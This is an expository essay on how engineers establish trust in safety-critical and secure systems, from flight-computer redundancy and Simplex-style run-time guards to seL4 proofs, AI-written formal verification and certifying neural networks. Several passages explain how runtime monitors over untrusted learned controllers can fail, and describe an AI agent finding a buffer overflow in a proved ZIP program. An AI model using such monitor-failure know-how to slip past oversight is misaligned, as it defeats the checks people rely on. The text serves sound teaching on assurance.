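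One explanation for why separately written programs fail on the same inputs is that some inputs are harder than others. Students who sit the same exam in separate rooms tend to get the same questions wrong, and programmers who never meet can mishandle the same difficult case. Their mistakes can be different and still affect the same inputs.

Advocates of N-version programming objected that the program was small and that the students had worked with less discipline than the method requires. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption that versions fail independently, and had never claimed that writing several versions was useless.

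Butler and Finelli point out that experiments on separately written versions of a program can only study joint failures that happen often enough to observe. Excellent programs fail too rarely for an experiment to show that their failures are independent, though it can show that mediocre programs' failures aren't. Writing several versions may still catch many faults, but engineers can't justify multiplying the versions' failure rates together, and without that step they have no figure anywhere near 10⁻⁹.

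### How the Boeing 777 votes

The 777 entered service in 1995 as Boeing's first airliner to control its main flight surfaces with electrical signals instead of cables. It has three primary flight computers, called channels, each with three processing units, called lanes. All nine lanes calculate the same commands.

The voting starts with the inputs. Three radio altimeters measure the height above the ground, and the flight computers use the middle reading. If the aircraft is at 200 feet and the altimeters show 198, 203 and 500, the computers use 203, whereas the average would be about 300. If one altimeter has already failed and the other two disagree by more than a set amount, the computers discard both readings because they can't determine which is right.

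Next, the three lanes in each channel compare their results, and two lanes that agree can mark the third as failed. The channels then exchange their commands, and each channel sends out the middle value. Four other electronic units move the surfaces according to these commands.

This redundancy also lets airlines keep flying with failed parts. FlightGlobal reports that a 777 can fly indefinitely with one of its nine lanes failed. Bartley says it may carry passengers for ten days with two failed lanes, provided they are in different channels, and for one day with one entire channel failed.

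Nine copies of one processor could all share a design fault. In the patent application *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems*, the Boeing engineer Ying Chin Yeh (2005) explains that the three lanes of each channel therefore use different processors and compilers. Yeh also proposes a cheaper design with two lanes. When two unlike lanes disagree, one of them must be wrong, but there is no way to identify which, so the channel has to switch itself off. With three lanes, the two that agree can outvote the faulty one, and the channel can keep running.

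Siewiorek and Narasimhan report in *Fault-Tolerant Architectures for Space and Avionics Applications* that Boeing used three compilers to translate a single source program, and concentrated on getting the requirements right instead of hiring separate teams of programmers. Boeing reasoned that every team would have worked from the same requirements, so a mistake in them would have reached every version. On the Airbus A330 and A340, the main and secondary flight computers have different processors, and different teams wrote their software with different tools. Both designs are vulnerable to a mistake in the requirements, and Boeing's is also vulnerable to a mistake in its single source program. For the reasons Butler and Finelli give, no feasible experiment could establish which is safer.

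The 777's reliability targets allow for some failures with a shared cause. The aircraft has three data buses, the cables that carry messages between the computers. The chance of losing one must be at most 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and the chance of losing all three at most 10⁻¹¹. If the buses failed independently and each only just met the first target, the chance of losing all three would be about 10⁻¹⁵, which is 10,000 times lower than the second target requires.

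Voting among the flight computers couldn't prevent the 2005 incident near Perth, because the same unit supplied false accelerometer data to all of them, so they could agree on the wrong response.

Redundancy can also lead people to relax other checks. Boeing had agreed to begin flight tests with finished flight-control computers, but told the FAA in March 1993 that it would have to use unfinished ones. People involved in the program told The Seattle Times, on condition of anonymity, that Boeing considered the change harmless because the aircraft had so many backups. That reasoning is good for a broken circuit board but weak for software, because all nine lanes run programs compiled from the same source. Boeing received the final version of the key flight-control software four weeks before it delivered the first aircraft.

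### Failing into a safe state

Some systems don't need to keep working after a failure, as long as they fail harmlessly. A train that loses its signalling can stop. Many spacecraft have a "safe mode" in which they switch off everything inessential, turn their solar panels towards the sun and wait for instructions. Siewiorek and Narasimhan note that engineers on the ground may then take days or weeks to find a solution.

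An aircraft can't stop in flight when something fails, and its computers may have to respond within milliseconds. But a single part can shut down safely if another can take over. Airbus arranges its flight computers in pairs, in which one issues commands and the other checks them. If their results differ by more than a set amount for long enough, the pair disconnects itself and a spare pair takes over.

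A system may also have a safe state at some times but not at others. The Mars Pathfinder spacecraft recovered from many faults by restarting its computer, which was acceptable during the seven-month cruise. Engineers switched this protection off for the descent because it was too slow and a restart at the wrong moment could have been worse than the fault.

If too much information is missing, the 777's computers continue in a simpler mode without some of the protective functions. If they can't continue at all, the units that move the surfaces stop using the computers' commands. As a last resort, the pilots can control two of the spoiler panels and the stabiliser through cables.

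### A simple guard over a complicated controller

Redundancy works best with parts that are already fairly trustworthy. A neural network that flies a drone may perform better than any conventional program, but nobody can trace its behaviour to requirements line by line. Engineers can still use it with run-time assurance, in which a simpler and better assured component, the guard, checks the network while it runs. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical division in which the guard has to meet level A and the complicated function only level C.

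The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a standard for using the approach on unmanned aircraft. Suppose a drone must stay inside a geofence, a boundary defined by coordinates. The system then has four parts:

1. The untrusted controller, here a neural network, proposes a command.
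2. A monitor reads the drone's position and speed and calculates where the drone would stop if the backup took over at the next check.
3. A switching rule lets the command through if that point is inside the fence, and otherwise hands control to the backup.
4. The backup brakes the drone and holds it in a hover.

The monitor has to act well before the drone reaches the fence. If the drone is flying straight at the fence at 20 metres per second and the backup can slow it by 4 metres per second every second, braking takes 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the backup needs half a second to take effect, the drone can travel another 12 metres before braking starts. With a possible position error of 5 metres, the monitor has to switch to the backup 67 metres from the fence.

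A monitor set to 67 metres could still act too late, because the neural network could speed the drone up during the 0.6 seconds before the brakes take effect. If the drone accelerated by 4 metres per second every second, it would reach 22.4 metres per second and travel about 80 metres in total before stopping. It would cross the fence even though the monitor, the switch and the brakes all worked as designed.

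To trust that the drone will stay inside, an engineer has to check the position sensor, the calculation, the switch and the brakes. The developer can retrain the neural network every week without repeating those checks, provided the new version can't make the drone fly faster or accelerate harder than the calculation assumes.

Some trials of learned controllers have used people as the guard. In 2022 and 2023 DARPA, the US military research agency, had AI software fly a modified F-16 fighter, the X-62A, on 21 test flights, some of which included mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. Pilots on board could switch the software off, and DARPA reported in 2024 that they never had to during the dogfights. By the 3/*n* rule, even 21 flights without an intervention would be compatible with needing one in every seven flights. That record would be too short to show that the flights were safe, so the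 case for their safety had to rest on the pilots' ability to take over in time.

### A channel that may be perfect

A guard can also solve part of the arithmetic problem that Knight and Leveson exposed, as Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed in their 2012 paper, *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*. They considered a system in which either of two channels can prevent an accident by itself. It pairs a complicated channel A with a channel B so simple that it may contain no dangerous faults.

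An accident requires both channels to fail on the same occasion, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does. The result is

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

Multiplying the probability that A fails by the probability that B is imperfect is legitimate because B either has a fault or doesn't before any input arrives. A difficult input can therefore make A more likely to fail without making B more likely to be imperfect. Multiplying isn't legitimate for two channels that both sometimes fail, because the same inputs may be difficult for both.

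Suppose A fails once in 1,000 demands, a rate that about 4,600 failure-free tests can support, and the engineers estimate a 1% chance that B has a dangerous fault. The chance that both fail is then at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per demand. Supporting that figure by testing the whole system would take about 460,000 failure-free tests.

The engineers still have to justify the 1%. Their doubts about the two channels may also be linked, for example if the same people wrote the requirements for both. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that those people overlooked a situation that arises on 1% of demands and in which both channels fail, this adds another 10⁻⁵ and doubles the total.

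The formula also covers only accidents in which B fails to act. If B acts when it shouldn't, it can cause harm while A is working perfectly, so A's reliability doesn't help. MCAS, a protective function, did harm this way. Engineers need a separate limit on false activations, based on B alone.

### What a guard can't check

A guard needs a definition of "unsafe" that a simple program can evaluate. Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* gives the geofence as an example, because its boundary is a set of coordinates. A simple program can't check whether an image classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat, because the program would itself have to recognise cats. Fenn and colleagues add that a learned function can produce outputs within the normal range that are unsafe in the circumstances.

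Sometimes designers can change the task so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus, which has to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles on a public street but doesn't need sophisticated perception on its own fenced track.

For a car in ordinary traffic, the guard usually has to rely on perception, and it may rely on the same perception as the component it checks. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first labelled her a vehicle, then "other", then a vehicle again, and after more changes it settled on a bicycle with 1.2 seconds left. Because the label kept changing, the software never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on this software's output would have checked the car's plans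 against the same faulty information.

Designers can give the guard its own sensors and its own, cruder model of its surroundings. It may only need to detect that something is there, not whether it is a cyclist or a box. But if the guard also learned from data, difficult inputs are a problem again. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a crash in San Francisco in which a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi. They doubt that any set of test data would have included such an event, so two separately trained systems might both have misinterpreted it.

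A guard without learned components tends to be crude. It might brake hard for a cardboard box when a lorry is close behind. The main system then has to plan around the guard as well as the traffic, and may reject a safe manoeuvre that would trigger the brakes. If false alarms are frequent, people may disable the guard. Investigators found that Uber had switched off its Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving.

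Crude safeguards also protect against only some dangers. The American Automobile Association tested automatic emergency braking and found it somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against side collisions at junctions. Braking also doesn't help when a robotaxi has already stopped in the path of a fire engine.

Nuclear power stations deal with false alarms by using several layers of control. The ordinary control system runs the reactor, a second system acts to keep it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if the reactor exceeds those limits. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strictest reliability target. The second system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive. Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same arrangement for cars. A second AI system with its own perception would handle most problems early and gently, perhaps by changing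 lanes, and a conventional emergency brake would remain as the last resort.

They also suggest fitting several emergency guards, each designed for a narrow set of conditions. Radar and hard braking might suit slow traffic, while on a motorway a camera system could look further ahead and reduce speed earlier. Another component would have to recognise the driving conditions and choose the guard. That component would also need strong assurance, because the wrong choice could leave a car travelling at motorway speed with a guard that looks only a short distance ahead.

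## How do security engineers establish trust when someone is attacking?

Rain, glare and broken sensors can defeat a safety guard, but they occur by chance. An attacker looks for the conditions in which a system fails and creates them on purpose. Failure rates from ordinary use are therefore much less informative about how a system will perform under attack.

A ZIP file compresses other files and records the size of each. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent attacked a program that unpacks ZIP files. If the recorded size was one of the 24 largest numbers that fit in 64 bits, the program set aside at most 23 bytes of memory and then tried to read an enormous amount of data into them. This kind of error, called a buffer overflow, can overwrite neighbouring data and sometimes lets an attacker take control of a computer. A 64-bit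 number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, so if the sizes were random, the error would occur in about one file in 770 quadrillion, and the program would look more reliable than a flight computer. But an attacker can cause the error deliberately by writing one of the 24 numbers into a file, and a 156-byte file was enough.

A failure rate is an average. If P(*x*) is the probability of input *x*, and *f*(*x*) is 1 when the system fails on that input and 0 when it doesn't, then

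failure rate = Σ P(*x*) · *f*(*x*)

In ordinary use, an input that causes a failure but occurs very rarely adds almost nothing to the failure rate. An attacker who finds that input can supply it every time, which makes the rate 1. Security engineers therefore have to ask whether such an input exists and how hard it would be to find.

Finding vulnerabilities is becoming easier. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in open-source software and rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated.

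### A small program that checks every access

The classic approach to this problem comes from a panel that advised the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972) wrote up the panel's conclusions in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. A hostile user of a shared computer already has an account and can run programs on it, so locks and guarded cables don't help. Anderson complained that the designers of existing systems had protected them only against accidents.

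The Air Force could hire "tiger teams" to try to break into a system. At the time, every known tiger team had succeeded. When a team breaks in, the owners learn about a flaw, but repairing the flaws it finds doesn't show that no others remain. If a team fails, Anderson argued, the owners still don't know how secure the system is, because another team might have been more skilful.

The panel proposed to build systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program. It compares each attempt with a table of permissions. The table might allow one user to read a file and another to change it, and give a third no access at all. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

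- It must run on every access, without exceptions.
- Nobody must be able to tamper with it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers, met none of the three requirements. The hardware normally confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and the hardware suspended the check while most of the operating system ran. The operating system could not credibly serve as the monitor itself, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

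A reference monitor is a guard like those on drones and cars, but its decisions are easier because it can look up in a simple table whether a program may read a file. Anderson assumed that the system had identified its users correctly and that the hardware worked. If someone steals a password, the monitor will let them see everything its owner may see. A malicious programmer could also hide a "trap door" in the operating system, or in the compiler that translates it.

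### Grading the design or grading the examination

Most buyers can't analyse a reference monitor themselves, so governments set up schemes to do it for them. Saltzer and Schroeder's (1975) glossary defines certifying a protection mechanism as checking that it is accurate, correct and complete, but few certificates have ever established that much.

The US Department of Defense came closest with its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, which it published in 1983 and revised in 1985. The book's grades ran from D, the lowest, to A1. For grade B3, a system's security mechanisms had to meet Anderson's three requirements, and the developer had to keep everything unrelated to security out of them. Grade A1 added no security features, but the developer had to express the security rules as a mathematical model, write a formal specification of the design and show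 that the design obeyed the model, using proofs where possible. The argument that the code matched the design could be informal.

A buyer could therefore learn something about a product's structure from its grade. But only a handful of products ever reached A1. Digital Equipment Corporation spent years on a system meant for A1 and cancelled it in 1990, partly because too few customers wanted it. The criteria also concentrated on keeping military secrets, and a bank or a hospital needs more than secrecy.

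The Common Criteria, which the US, Canada and several European countries developed in the 1990s, replaced the Orange Book. An evaluation begins with a security target, a document that lists the threats the product should resist, the functions it should have and the assumptions about its surroundings. The evaluation assurance level (EAL) indicates how thoroughly a laboratory examined the product against that target, from EAL1, which involves basic testing, to EAL7, which requires formal methods. A plus sign after the level means the laboratory did some work beyond it.

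The level describes how a product was examined, so a product can receive a high level with an undemanding target. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received EAL4+ in 2002. The requirements behind its target assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and called for protection against inadvertent or casual attempts to break in. Thirty years earlier, Anderson's panel had identified the hostile user as the main unsolved problem. A buyer could not have learned from the level alone that the evaluation left out hostile users.

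### Certified chips with weak keys

In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that chips from the German manufacturer Infineon produced weak encryption keys, a flaw that became known as ROCA. According to their research group's page, CRoCS's *ROCA*, the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified to EAL5+ and to the American standard FIPS 140-2.

The keys were for RSA, a method of encrypting and signing data. An RSA key starts with two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, and the public part contains their product. Anyone who can recover the primes from the product can sign documents as the key's owner. Finding large primes takes a slow chip a long time, so Infineon's software used a shortcut. It looked only at numbers of the form

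*p* = *k* · *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

where *M* is the product of many small primes, and *k* and *a* are random. A number of this form is never divisible by any of the small primes in *M*, which saves the chip many failed attempts.

The shortcut also leaves far fewer primes to choose from. In a 512-bit key, each prime has 256 bits, and there are more than 2²⁴⁷ primes of that length. Infineon's formula leaves 37 bits of freedom in *k* and 62 in *a*, so it can produce at most 2⁹⁹. That is still too many to try one by one, but a method by the mathematician Don Coppersmith can recover a whole prime from partial information, and the pattern in Infineon's primes gives enough information to use it. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2048-bit key would take at most about 141 years on one processor, or less than two months on a thousand. SecurityWeek's *Experts Find Faster Way to Exploit Infineon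 Chip Crypto Flaw* reports that others soon sped up the attack.

Testing whether the keys worked would not have found this pattern, because they encrypted and signed correctly. The researchers found it from the outside, by studying large numbers of keys that the chips had generated.

The flaw affected millions of smartcards and computer security chips. Black Duck's *What is ROCA?* reports that it affected 55% of citizens in Estonia, where people use identity cards to sign contracts and vote. A news headline cited in RSA's *ROCA* (2017) put the number of cards at 750,000. According to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), Estonia blocked the cards on 3 November and issued new certificates, and officials had seen no evidence that anyone had misused the flaw.

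RSA, a security company, partly defended Infineon. It argued that the case differed from the usual one of a company inventing its own cryptography, because the mathematical flaw was subtle and had only recently been discovered. Infineon said that the method dated from 2000 and that Germany's information security agency had certified the software without finding a weakness.

This is a fair defence of the people involved, since evaluators mostly check a product against the attacks they know about. But if a laboratory would have passed the chip with or without the flaw, the certificate gives a buyer no evidence that the flaw was absent. The chip's owners could reasonably conclude that experts had examined the design with some care, but not that nobody could work out their keys.

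Compliance scores can also be wrong about things the holder could easily have checked. Many US defence contractors must score themselves against a list of security measures, on a scale from −203 to 110. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported 104 in January 2021. According to the US Department of Justice, a consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142. It corrected the figure only in June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. Competent people had looked and missed the ROCA flaw, whereas MORSECORP's customers had relied on a score the company gave itself.

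### A kernel with a proof

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can use which parts of the computer. Researchers in Australia designed one called seL4 to be small enough to prove correct, and completed the first proof in 2009. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, while GCOS III had at least 200,000 instructions.

In seL4, a program can use a piece of memory or contact another program only if it holds a capability, which Saltzer describes as an unforgeable ticket. The seL4 kernel checks the ticket at each request, much as Anderson's reference monitor checks its table. Researchers wrote a precise specification of what the kernel should do, then proved that the code meets it for every possible input (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026, *The proof is in the spec*). The proof rules out buffer overflows and many other common errors in the kernel's code, as long as its assumptions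 hold.

Further proofs show that the specification itself provides integrity, meaning that a program can't change data without permission, and confidentiality, meaning that it can't read data without permission. These proofs apply to particular processor designs. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains them, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026. In June it had verified a version for RISC-V processors that also controls how much time each program gets, as partitioning does on an aircraft computer.

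The original work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for each line of code. At that rate, proving a system as large as Windows would have been infeasible.

The proofs also assume that the processor behaves as its manual describes, and that the kernel's start-up code and a few hundred lines written directly in machine instructions are correct. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing, so one program could still learn another's secrets by measuring how long operations take. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws that let programs extract secrets in this way from most of the processors then in use. No proof about a kernel's code could have ruled them out, because the flaws were in the processors.

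### Attacking a helicopter in flight

DARPA tested these ideas on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. One vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Quanta Magazine reported in 2016 that hackers could have taken over the original version almost as easily as a home Wi-Fi network.

The engineers divided the software on the helicopter's mission computer into compartments, with seL4 keeping them apart, and allowed only the connections that the mission needed. They did this without rewriting all the helicopter's software. The camera's software ran on an ordinary copy of Linux inside one compartment, and nobody proved anything about it.

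In 2015 DARPA then gave professional attackers six weeks with the helicopter's computers and control of one compartment from the start, which is more than a real attacker could expect. They couldn't get out of that compartment or disrupt the helicopter. In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, and colleagues describe a February 2017 mission in Arizona that the helicopter flew while under attack from rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew on safely, and the safety pilot on board didn't touch the controls.

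A failed attack shows very little by Anderson's reasoning, but this one is more convincing because the proof covers every input, not just the ones this team tried. The attackers could have escaped from the compartment only through a mistake in something the proof assumed, such as the hardware or the list of permitted connections, and the trial tested those assumptions for six weeks. The engineers could leave the camera's software unproved because the architecture isolated the camera from the flight controls.

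The trials don't show how much each of these contributed. Measuring that would have required attacking the same helicopter with the same compartments on an ordinary kernel. Isolation, like partitioning on an airliner, also doesn't stop false data from arriving through a permitted connection, such as a false position from fake satellite navigation signals.

### Proofs written by AI

Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would make such proofs far cheaper. Language models make mistakes, but a wrong proof does no harm because a small checking program rejects it and the model has to try again. He expected this to bring formal verification into ordinary software development.

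By October 2026 much of this had happened. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries are collections of code that other programs use, for example to open images or compressed files. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the work took a few weeks.

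The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Google runs such tests continuously on open-source software. A fuzz test can only sample the possible inputs, so Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of the tests into statements that the compiled test program will finish normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed built-in check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote the proofs and a checker called Rocq accepted them, in some cases after Claude had repaired bugs in the libraries.

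This is much less than the seL4 researchers proved about their kernel. A library that turned every photograph black would satisfy the statement as long as it didn't crash. EconoTimes notes that the proofs cover only the chosen entry points, in programs that do one thing at a time with a fixed amount of memory. They also rely on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor, but most laptops and phones use other processors. Users still need to know that the program they install matches the one in the proof. The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years therefore overstates how much the cost has fallen, though proving even this much about 123 libraries would have been far too expensive a few years earlier.

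Other groups are extending the method. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, October 2026) presents a proof about an entire program running on Linux with an x86 processor, the type in most laptops and servers. Because the proof is about the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents went beyond the absence of crashes and proved security properties of the code that encrypts messages in Signal, a messaging app. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which lets a conversation become private again after keys are stolen. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the agents examined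 a small program for one-to-one conversations, not everything in Signal's library.

### What the checker can't check

The length of these proofs matters less than it might seem, because the checker verifies them and no person has to read them. Published counts differ. For the Anthropic project, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the figure in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion lines. For Signal, Chaudhuri and colleagues give 6.5 million lines, while the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million".

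People still have to read the statement the agents proved and the model of the machine. For Signal, these come to about 26,000 lines, three times the length of the seL4 kernel. An error in them would undermine the result even if the checker worked correctly. Anderson wanted the security mechanism to be small enough to analyse completely, and the same requirement now applies to the specification.

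AI models are also less reliable at writing specifications than at writing proofs. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark example in which the testers supplied a deliberately false step: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding two to the exponent multiplies the result by nine. An AI model translating the step into formal language added the condition that *x* is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. A checker would accept the proof, which would be logically valid.

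AI-written formal statements often pass automated checks without matching what they are meant to describe. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, the checker could process 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, models' formal descriptions of existing software scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code. When Claude described the program Etcd, it largely reproduced the appendix of a well-known paper on the method that Etcd uses.

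Checkers have bugs too, although Kleppmann considered it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past one. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how a bug in Lean, the checker that the Signal project used, let through a bogus proof of the theorem that is only a few lines long. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Earlier proofs aren't necessarily wrong, and they are easy to recheck with a corrected version. But an AI agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts its proof might find such a bug by accident.

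The ZIP program shows both the value and the limits of a proof under attack. AI agents had written it and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. The attacking agent, which didn't know about the proof, ran nearly 106 million tests and found no memory errors in the program's own code. The buffer overflow it found was in Lean's supporting software, which the proof depended on but didn't cover. The agent also found that a false file size could crash the part of the program that reads ZIP headers, and nobody had proved anything about that part.

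Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to say which properties have been proved. This is easier for a file compressor than for a user interface or a neural network, where there may be no agreed definition of correct behaviour to check the software against. Where a definition exists, a developer can at least test the mathematical model against the real program. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running both on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This can't prove that they always agree, but it catches some mistakes with little effort.

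## Can aviation's methods be applied to a component trained on data?

Aircraft makers want to use neural networks for jobs that nobody knows how to specify completely. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer give perception in poor visibility as an example in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. A programmer can write down when an aircraft's spoilers should rise, but nobody can list the pixel patterns that show that an aircraft is two metres left of a runway's centre line. Developers instead collect thousands of images labelled with the right answers, and a training program adjusts a network's numbers until its outputs are close to those answers.

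Software trained on data doesn't fit DO-178C, which relies on written requirements and on tracing every piece of code to a requirement. According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, the assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

### What stops working

In a learned component, the training data take the place of written requirements. Each labelled image acts as a requirement for one case. But a reviewer can't read a hundred thousand images like a specification, and gaps are hard to notice. If the images include no snow, a reviewer will notice only by thinking to check for it, whereas a missing case in a table of requirements shows up as an empty cell.

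Tracing code to requirements also fails for a neural network. The program that runs the network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, which a programmer can easily trace to a requirement, but the network's behaviour comes from the numbers it multiplies by, called weights. Most weights influence most answers, so nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves, or delete the weights that serve none.

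Code coverage also becomes much less informative, because a single image can run every statement in the loop. Suppose a network has 32 intermediate units of a common type called ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Each unit makes one yes-or-no decision. A handful of images might produce both outcomes of every decision, which is all that even level A requires for a decision with a single condition. But 32 decisions can combine in up to 2³² ways, or about 4.3 billion, and the network applies a different formula for each combination. Full coverage would therefore provide almost no evidence about the formulas that the tests missed.

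### A runway system on paper

In a project for the FAA, engineers from the GE companies tried to apply the rest of aviation's process to a neural network. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft pointing along the middle of the runway after touchdown, which might be needed if the pilots were incapacitated.

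The system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own input filter and neural network. The filter is supposed to block images unlike those in the training data. The network uses every other image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its nose and that line. A flight management system combines the three sets of estimates, and the autopilot steers.

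The hazard assessment begins as it would for any aircraft system. The engineers ask what happens if the steering stops working or steers the wrong way. They rate both failures as catastrophic, which makes the function level A. Then they list ways in which a network could contribute to either failure. Slight noise or tilt in an image might change the network's answer. A replacement camera might produce images so different from the training data that the filter blocks them and the autopilot gets no answer.

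Paul and colleagues also count an ordinary wrong answer as a failure condition, even though nobody expects a network to be right every time. When conventional software gives a wrong answer, a programmer can find and remove the fault that caused it, but a network can give a wrong answer without any identifiable fault, so engineers have to plan for errors they can't eliminate.

The network is tiny. Stanford researchers had trained it on images from a flight simulator and simplified the task so that they could analyse the network with a verification tool. They cropped each image, converted it to greyscale, divided it into 128 boxes and kept only the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each box. The network receives those 128 numbers and passes them through layers of 16, 8 and 8 units to its two outputs. It has 2,290 adjustable numbers if every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

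The researchers trained networks on mornings, afternoons, overcast skies and nights separately, and one network on everything. The combined network had 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images. The table shows the errors, with a lower figure meaning better estimates:

| Trained on | Morning test | Afternoon test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
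| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

These are useful records of behaviour. The network trained on mornings did well on overcast days but very badly at night, and its morning results did not indicate that weakness. Training on all the data helped a great deal. The combined network even did better at night than the network trained only on nights, but its night figure was still about five times its daytime figure. The input filter doesn't protect against this weakness, because the training data included night images, so they wouldn't look unusual.

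The figures are averages of squared errors in position and angle together, so they can't be read as metres. An average of 16 could mean an error of 4 on every image, or an error of 40 on one image in a hundred and none on the others. A network with the second pattern would be far more likely to steer an aircraft onto the grass. To tell the two patterns apart, the engineers would have to decide how large an error is dangerous and count the images with errors above that limit. The sample requirement for the network sets no such limit. It only covers computing the angle between the aircraft and the runway, and doesn't mention the distance from the centre line.

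Even if no test image had produced a dangerous error, the 3/*n* rule would support an upper limit on the error rate of only about one in 8,800 images. The images are also far from independent, because they show one runway from one type of aircraft, at one frame per second, through a simulated camera on the right wing.

### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

To build an argument without DO-178C's list of objectives, Paul and colleagues use the Overarching Properties, three properties that the NASA researcher Michael Holloway set out in 2019. The FAA and NASA are considering them as the basis of an alternative route to approval for software that existing standards don't suit. A product has to possess all three:

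- **Intent:** what the developers have defined as the intended behaviour is correct and complete, compared with what people actually want.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the definition requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the definition doesn't call for has no unacceptable effect.

Intent corresponds to validation and Correctness to verification. For a network, Intent also covers the training data, which must match the conditions the aircraft will meet and contain no wrong or malicious examples. For Correctness, development and checking are separate activities that use separate data. Otherwise the developers could tune the network to the images used to test it.

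Innocuity is the hardest to show. Engineers cannot divide a network into wanted and unwanted parts as they can with traceable code, so Paul and colleagues use a different argument. The engineers identify every way the component could contribute to an unacceptable effect and write a requirement to address each one, either in the component or in the system that receives its output. If the requirements cover every dangerous behaviour, it does not matter which part of the network causes it.

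That reasoning holds only if the list is complete. Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that this is hard to prove for systems operating in the real world. Boeing's engineers listed hazards for MCAS but missed the sensor failure that occurred on both accident flights. One of the sample requirements has a similar limit. It calls for training data that exercise "all known" variations of the input, apart from deliberate attacks, but a network might handle an unknown variation badly.

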